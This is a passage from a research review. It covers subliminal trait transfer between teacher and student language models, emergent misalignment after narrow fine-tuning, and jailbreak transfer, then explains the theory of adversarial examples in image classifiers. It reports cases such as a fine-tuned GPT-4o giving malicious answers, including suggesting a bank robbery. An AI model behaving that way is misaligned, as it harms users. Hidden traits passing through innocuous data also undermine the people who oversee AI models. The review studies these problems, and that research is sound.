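The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are, even if they are just number sequences. This guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models that had started from different weights.

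Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The vector affects both the teacher's animal preference and its choice of numbers. Its effect on the numbers depends on details of the teacher's weights, so a different model learns little of the preference from those numbers.

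The trait can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to prefer wolves with its standard opening instruction present. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of test answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent with the instruction and 12.9 per cent without it. They also reported that transfer peaks when LoRA allows a moderate number of directions, but when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each setting, fewer directions almost always meant more transfer instead.

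A shared starting point helps greatly but is not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, using number sequences. It counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are for successful runs only.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in probability |
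|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these effects was statistically reliable. Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, while OLMo students kept only 5 to 36 per cent. In a second set-up, where the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage.

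A broader pattern does recur across model families. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student trained to acquire one preference also tends to acquire related ones, such as preferences for similar animals. In that experiment, however, the teacher and student always came from the same base model.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it.

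*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained using only a score for each answer.

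The leading explanation is that the model already represents various characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning strengthens the bad ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activations that grew stronger after fine-tuning, and found one associated with a toxic persona. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four models with downloadable weights.

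*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives direct evidence that such directions exist before fine-tuning. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, blocking a small set of them during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

A numerical regularity also holds across families. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona inside the training subject and outside it. They converted both rates with the inverse of the normal curve, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches out values near 0 and 1. Approximately,

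$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate outside}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate inside})$$

Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell on nearly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along that line. Training only the later layers lowered the slope for unsafe behaviour, so the model still learned the narrow task but the unsafe behaviour spread less beyond it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies from question to question and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear. Vetter and colleagues traced persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers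 should study emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from training data, without describing models as if they were human. The experiments on internal directions are compatible with this view, since they identify what fine-tuning changes without requiring a model to have a character in any human sense.

Each model develops emergent misalignment independently, probably because all of them learned from similar text. Subliminal learning through numbers is tied far more closely to one set of weights. Adversarial transfer is more like emergent misalignment, since it persists across changes in starting weights, architecture and training images.

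### From similar representations to shared attacks

The same attacks might fool two networks that represent images in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes a similar link for language models, and uses the nearest-neighbour measure to predict whether a prompt that gets round one model's safety training will also work on another.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses a simple model that shows why the inference can fail. Suppose a network turns an image $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes the score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network rotates both the representation and the weights by the same rotation $Q$. The rotations cancel:

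$$(Qw) \cdot (Q\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The networks give every image the same score, so any perturbation of the image that fools one also fools the other. If the attacker instead alters the representation directly, the most damaging change of length $\varepsilon$ for the first network lowers its score by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, but lowers the second network's score by only $\varepsilon\|w\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In a space with many dimensions, a random rotation makes this angle close to 90 degrees, so the change has almost no effect on the second network's score.

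Rotation preserves every distance, so the nearest-neighbour score for these networks is exactly 1. Attacks can therefore transfer perfectly or hardly at all between networks that are perfectly similar on this measure, depending on where the attack is applied. Attacks can also transfer when similarity is low. If the second network's representation were stretched and its weights adjusted to compensate, its nearest neighbours might change, but it would still compute the same output scores and misclassify the same altered images.

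Experiments on image classifiers match the model because attacks on the input transferred, while attacks on internal representations did not. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also reports that text jailbreaks transfer well between models that accept both text and images, and cites earlier work in which image jailbreaks did not.

Real networks are rarely exact rotations of one another, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. Researchers usually measure similarity on natural images, but an attack depends on how a network responds to small changes around those images. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises a target network's loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, and the nearest-neighbour score does not measure that gradient. Liu and colleagues found that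 the gradients of two networks can be almost at right angles even when the same large perturbations fool both.

Attacks also transfer between models that have no hidden layers, and so hardly any representations to compare. Papernot and colleagues found that attacks made for logistic regression fooled decision trees. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers still need consistent and fair ways to compare transfer. Similar representations may make shared attacks more likely, but tests of which patterns the networks use give stronger evidence for a common cause. These tests include experiments that train new networks on mislabelled attacked images.

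## The linearity explanation and the tilted-boundary alternative

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training images that don't appear in new ones. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. In this view, tiny pockets of misclassified images are scattered throughout the space of images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, argues instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

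### How tiny changes add up

The argument begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w \cdot (x+\delta) - w \cdot x = w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative, so $\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L∞ budget $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $n$, but the change in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

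A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With weights of size 0.01 and the usual budget of 8/255, the coordinated change moves the score by

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$$

If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every number by 8 levels, so they have the same size in either norm, but the coordinated one moves the score $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times as far. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, the ratio is about 388. This would explain why such small perturbations work and why random noise of the same size does almost nothing.

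The argument also depends on deep networks behaving almost linearly near an input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers want near-linear behaviour because it makes networks easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. Older sigmoid units follow an S-shaped curve, but designers tune them to stay mostly on the straighter middle part.

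### The single-step attack

If the loss is nearly linear around an image, one gradient is enough to find a damaging perturbation:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which PGD repeats in smaller steps. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet then labelled a gibbon. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. A classifier should not react to changes of that size, since the file format discards anything finer.

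They also measured how often the attack worked across whole test sets. The table includes softmax regression, which is linear, and maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. It also includes a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

| Model and dataset | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
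|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was very low, whereas its confidence on clean images averaged 60.6 per cent. The group tried to build deeper models with similar units, but every version that resisted attack fitted its training data poorly. They suspect that making networks easy to train conflicts with making them resistant to attack.

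In another test, they moved a handwritten 4 steadily along the attack direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional bends. The wrong answers covered a long unbroken stretch, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets.

### Why linear models would share attacks

In a linear model, any perturbation works if it has a positive dot product with the gradient and is long enough. Many directions meet this condition, so an attack on one model has a fair chance of working on another. Different models also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this is because the models all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, and that classifier's weights change little when it is trained on a different sample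 of the data.

To test this, they attacked a maxout network on MNIST and ran softmax regression and an RBF network on the resulting images. Among images that both models being compared got wrong, softmax regression, a linear model, chose the maxout network's label 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the RBF network. The RBF network still agreed far more often than it would have by guessing among the nine wrong digits. The researchers take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, though some digits may be easy for any model to confuse.

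Later evidence is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues found that shifting images along the direction between average digits reduced the accuracy of both linear and deep models, which suggests that the models share a linear component. But Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients on ImageNet were nearly perpendicular to each other, which would not happen if all the networks closely resembled one linear classifier.

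### Curvature, and linear models that resist attack

If a two-class network were exactly linear throughout the budget, the single step would already be the strongest possible L∞ attack, and repeating it would not help. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, note that networks trained to withstand single-step attacks are still vulnerable to multi-step ones. The loss of such a network must therefore curve sharply within the budget. Training on single-step attacks may itself have created that curvature, since a network can defeat such an attack by curving the loss so that the first gradient points in a poor direction. The result shows that a network can be vulnerable without being linear, but it is weaker evidence of how curved ordinary networks are.

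In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) question whether linearity and many inputs are enough to cause adversarial examples. They accept that $w \cdot \delta$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but point out that the score $w \cdot x$ does too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of $w \cdot \delta$ to $w \cdot x$ then stays the same.

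They tested this by training linear support vector machines to separate 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then with the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the digits took an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, each is a change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the attack any less visible. (Enlarging a digit adds no information, so the test leaves open whether more detailed pictures would offer an attacker new faint clues.)

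Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. They trained it on images of 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives nearly equal weight to every pixel in the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also place that picture between the two classes. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high-dimensional input are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

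The disagreement comes down to how well the weights line up with the images. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the distance from an image to the boundary, as a fraction of the image's own length, is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\| \, \|x\|} = |\cos\varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the weights and the image. If the weights follow a pattern that dominates the images, this fraction can stay large however many pixels there are. If the weights have nothing to do with the images, it is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/55 for CIFAR-10. A large number of inputs therefore makes a linear classifier fragile only if its weights are poorly aligned with the data.

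### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin explain how an accurate classifier could end up with such weights. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The training data barely constrain the boundary along the directions of little variation, so it can tilt and pass close to the images without misclassifying them.

Suppose that the images of two classes sit at +1 and −1 on a horizontal axis and do not vary vertically. An upright boundary at zero is a distance of 1 from every image. If the boundary leans by an angle $\theta$, it still separates the classes perfectly, but its distance from the images falls to $\cos\theta$, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. At 89 degrees, the shortest path from an image across the boundary is almost vertical, a direction in which real images never differ. A perturbation in that direction need not look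 like either class, which would explain why it looks like noise to people.

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, but a small variation along the tilting direction makes little difference. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2 per cent of the data, but brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance from a typical point.

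They propose that overfitting causes the tilt. To show this, they replaced 5 per cent of the black-and-white toy images with pure noise, so no classifier could get below a 2.5 per cent error rate on new images. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training example, the boundary tilted by only about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted all the noise images, its boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and it became vulnerable to faint, grainy perturbations like those that fool GoogLeNet. Weaker regularisation also increased the tilt on MNIST, and at the weakest settings accuracy on new digits fell too.

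Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear version of this tilting affects deep networks, but did not test it on them. Overfitting is a doubtful cause of tilting in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that standard remedies for overfitting gave little protection, and an ensemble that averaged twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the attacked digits. Overfitting also does not readily explain why attacks transfer between networks. If each network's boundary tilted because of accidents in its own training images, networks trained on separate halves of MNIST should tilt in different ways, but Szegedy and colleagues found that enlarged attacks often worked on both.

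A boundary can also tilt, leaving a classifier accurate but fragile, without obvious overfitting. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled MNIST so that the images varied equally in all directions, and tuned the regularisation for the best performance, the classifier's error rate on new digits was only 1.5 per cent. But in the original pixels, its boundary was so close to the digits that even random noise could change the answer. The rescaling had inflated directions in which the digits barely vary, and the classifier relied heavily on them.

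*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. A gradient is generally perpendicular to the decision boundary, so removing the tilt would turn the gradient towards directions in which real images differ. That fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the gradients of robust networks follow the visible parts of an object. But the finding isn't specific evidence for tilting, because a network that had simply stopped using faint clues should show the same change.

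### Theorems about random weights

Since 2020, mathematicians have revived a form of the linear account by proving that networks with random weights, from which training normally starts, have adversarial examples. In these theorems the network outputs a single number $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer, and an adversarial example is an input near $x$ that reverses the sign.

Most of the proofs follow the same steps. Scale an input with $d$ numbers so that its length is $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the output $f(x)$ is then no larger than about 1, and the gradient has a length of about 1. The gradient also stays almost constant over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so the function is nearly linear there. A step of length about 1 against the output's sign is therefore enough to reverse it:

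$$x' = x - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(f(x)) \, \nabla f(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is the same $1/\sqrt{d}$ fraction as for a linear classifier with unrelated weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5, a perturbation of this size has an L2 norm of about 0.5, which happens to equal the usual budget. The theorems leave out constant factors, so the match is only a rough indication of scale.

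Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these results in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost all random weights, gradient descent in small steps reverses the network's answer at about this distance, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so the weakness comes from the network. Arguments from concentration of measure instead derive the weakness from how the data are spread out, so they apply to every classifier.

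Later theorems relaxed the conditions. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step is enough for two-layer networks with many more units, and presented this as support for Goodfellow's hypothesis. They add that for ReLU networks the same direction would work for different inputs, which makes it a universal perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths do not differ too much. They also proved that a sufficiently deep random network can be almost constant, in which case no nearby input changes the sign of its output. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limits on width and allowed many other kinds of unit. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only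 along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

These results concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers in this field are convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks of any width without relying on linearity. The proof considers all the inputs reachable by rotating the original. The network answers positively on a substantial share of these inputs and negatively on another, and in a space with many dimensions almost every point is close to any set that large. An input with the opposite answer is therefore almost always nearby, but the proof gives no way to find it, and the guaranteed distance is longer than in the earlier theorems.

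Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed both gaps in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, with probability at least 95 per cent, a single gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ reverses the answer, where $d$ now counts all the numbers in the input. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a random linear classifier needs a step of that order. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes ReLU, though they expect a similar result for it. It also limits how fast the number of channels (values stored at each position) can grow between layers, and requires more channels as the image gets larger. Colour photographs have only three channels, so the theorem fits them loosely at best.

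### From random weights to trained ones

A network with random weights has not learned to classify anything, so reversing its answer does not turn a correct classification into a mistake. Training also changes the quantities the proofs depend on. It aligns the weights with patterns in the images and pushes the outputs for training images away from zero, and both changes can move the boundary further from the images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Adversarial training can start from the same random weights as ordinary training and produce a much more robust network, so the starting weights do not determine how robust the trained network will be.

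In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham tested networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so the theorem's distance would be about 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That roughly matches the theorem's distance, but the experiment does not show that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

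Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that some of the initial randomness can survive training. They study a two-layer network whose training images all lie in a flat subspace of the input space. For an image $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the gradient for the weights $w_i$ of hidden unit $i$ is

$$\nabla_{w_i} L = L'\big(y f(x)\big) \, y \, u_i \, \sigma'(w_i \cdot x) \, x$$

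where $u_i$ is the unit's output weight and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the ReLU. Everything in front of the final $x$ is a single number, so each training step only adds multiples of training images to $w_i$. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to all the images never changes.

These leftover random weights tilt the boundary even if the network has not overfitted. Melamed and colleagues show that the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

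$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

with high probability, where $k/m$ is the share of hidden units that are active and $\ell/d$ is the share of directions that the data do not use. If half the units are active and the data use 216 of 3,072 directions, the bound is about 0.48. They also prove that, when the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units, one small perturbation in those directions can change the answer for many inputs. Starting from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty that shrinks all the weights during training, makes the network more robust.

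The proof covers only two-layer networks in which just the first layer is trained. Real images also do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance, but the images vary slightly in other directions, so training can change the weights there too. The mechanism also does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks that start from different random weights would differ in the part of those weights that training leaves unchanged. BenShmuel's measurements support this objection, since attack directions lined up only once training began.

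## High-dimensional geometry and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

In spaces with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size. This is called concentration of measure, and under certain conditions it makes adversarial examples inevitable for every classifier, including a person.

### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, about 45 per cent of the surface lies more than 0.1 from the southern hemisphere, measured along the surface.

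On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, each point has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/55, or 0.018. One of these coordinates measures how far north of the equator the point is. A random point almost never lies at least 0.1 north, because this coordinate would have to be more than five times its typical size.

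Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a standard bound. In $n$ dimensions, the share of the sphere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the southern half is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}} \, \exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

For $n = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 1.3 points in 10 million lie further away than $\varepsilon$. This distance is short, since two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

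The same bound holds for any set that covers half the sphere, however scattered or oddly shaped. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem. It says that, among all sets of that size, a half sphere has the fewest points within any given distance of it. Much smaller sets are also close to almost everything. A cap around the north pole that covers only 1 per cent of this sphere reaches down to within 0.042 of the equator, where nearly all the other points are. (The same kind of inequality lies behind Daniely's proof for random convolutional networks.)

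### Why a few errors are enough

Suppose that a classifier gets some inputs wrong, and call the set of those inputs $E$. If the inputs cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly and $E$ is not too small, most inputs must lie close to $E$. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, derived a limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error, which is approximately

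$$d(E) \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\mu(E)\right)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\mu(E)$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 3,072 dimensions, the distance is at most 0.042 for an error rate of 1 per cent and at most 0.086 for an error rate of one in a million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore only about doubles the maximum distance.

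To see how real networks compare with this limit, the group trained them to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The group attacked it with a version of PGD that returned each point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct answer could not change. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

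A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close. It computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and it answers "outer sphere" if the result is positive. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between about 0.59 and 1. But a typical point has its length divided among all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends almost entirely on the average of the $\alpha_i$. Many of them can be wrong without causing errors on random points. An attacker can then move a point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong, so that this coefficient counts for more.

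After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, although more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were wrong. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution and trained it further, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, as the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose.

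The group also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far from typical points as the formula allows. So the only way to make a network much more robust on this task is to reduce its error rate. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to any distribution of inputs with the same concentration property.

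The theorem applies only to classifiers that already make mistakes, so it doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable on the spheres. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the origin and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can fool it.

### Extending the argument to images

Shafahi and colleagues removed the requirement that the classifier make mistakes. They treat an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different answer, with probability at least

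$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*.)

If two classes each filled half of the cube evenly, $U$ would be 2. An attack would then be possible on at least 71 per cent of images at an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and on more than 98 per cent at a distance of 1. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical image grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the same distance is a smaller change relative to the image as images get larger.

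The guarantee depends on $U$, however. If a class filled a cube half as wide in every direction, its images would still look like random static, but $U$ would be $2^{3072}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 26, which is more than the distance of 22.6 between two images of random pixels. The theorem is also weak for L∞ budgets, the most common kind. At 8/255 the formula guarantees nothing even for classes that fill the full cube, and Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve it much.

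Applying the theorem to a perfect classifier also raises a problem. If such a classifier changes its answer, the altered image belongs to another class, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem would then mean that the true classes lie almost next to each other, and that people should also change their answers after tiny alterations.

Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved a related result in 2018 for pictures from a generative model, which makes each picture from a list of random numbers called a code. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the codes are concentrated. If a classifier also divides the generated pictures equally between two classes, at least 95 per cent of the codes lie within a distance of 2 of a code whose picture gets the other answer. When the generative model is smooth, so that moving a code by 1 changes the picture by at most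 $L$, a change of at most $2L$ to any of these pictures is enough to change the classifier's answer.

This avoids assuming that images fill the cube, because the pictures can occupy a thin, curved part of it. But Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) object in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that such results describe simulated images, which may be distributed differently from real ones.

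### Errors under random noise

Ford and colleagues applied the same geometry to noisy images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Take one image and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its values. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within a distance of

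$$-\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a length of about 5.5. If the network gets just 1 per cent of the noisy copies wrong, half of them are within 0.23 of an error, a step 24 times shorter than the noise itself.

This argument needs no assumption about how natural images are distributed, because the researchers add the noise themselves and know its distribution. It also shows how much larger random changes must be than chosen ones to cause errors. If a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 from an image, random noise needs a standard deviation of about 55 levels out of 255 for 1 per cent of the noisy copies to cross it, while an attacker needs an average change of only about 2 levels. But the argument takes the network's error rate in noise as given, so it connects those errors to adversarial examples without explaining the cause of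 either.

### Measuring concentration in real datasets

The other theorems apply to real images only if those images are concentrated in the required sense, and researchers have tested this. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, asked where a classifier's errors could lie so that as few images as possible were near them. In symbols, they estimated

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \min_{E:\; \mu(E) \ge \alpha} \mu(E_\varepsilon)$$

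where $\mu(E)$ is the share of images in the error set $E$, and $E_\varepsilon$ contains every image within $\varepsilon$ of that set. A classifier that gets a share $\alpha$ of images wrong must fail on at least a share $h$ under attack. If real images were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere, $h$ would be close to 1.

The group searched for the best error sets by sorting similar images into boxes and placing the errors outside them. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a set that contained 5.94 per cent of the test images and had only 18.13 per cent within reach. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7 per cent of images without an attack and 52.96 per cent with one. An error set of similar size, containing 14.22 per cent of the images, had 29.21 per cent within reach, so concentration could account for only part of that network's failures.

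Prescott and colleagues searched instead among half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut. They chose directions in which images vary widely, so that few images lie close to the cut. On artificial data for which the true answer was 84.13 per cent, their method gave 84.18 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they found a half-space containing 5.22 per cent of the images, with only 6.28 per cent either inside it or within a distance of 8/255.

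| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Share of images wrong without attack | Share wrong or within reach of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Best set found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| Best set found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Ordinary network | 5.22% | 100% |
| Most robust network on RobustBench | 6.4% | 24.72% |

An attacker gains only about one percentage point against the best error set, compared with almost 95 points against an ordinary network. Concentration therefore cannot be the main reason ordinary networks fail on CIFAR-10.

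The measurements do not show that anyone could train a classifier whose errors fall in such favourable places. It would have to be right about every image outside the error set and about everything close to those images, including images near the border between two classes. The search also ignores what the images show. A later paper, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), argues that a realistic limit must take the labels into account. The true limit may therefore be below 93.7 per cent, but concentration alone does not bring it close to zero.

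### When robust classifiers can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what data must look like if a robust classifier exists. For a classifier to be robust on an image, the image must lie inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its boundary. For example, removing an outer layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about $10^{-141}$ of the original volume.

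Robustly classified images must therefore occupy a tiny part of the space. Pal and colleagues prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a set $S$ with

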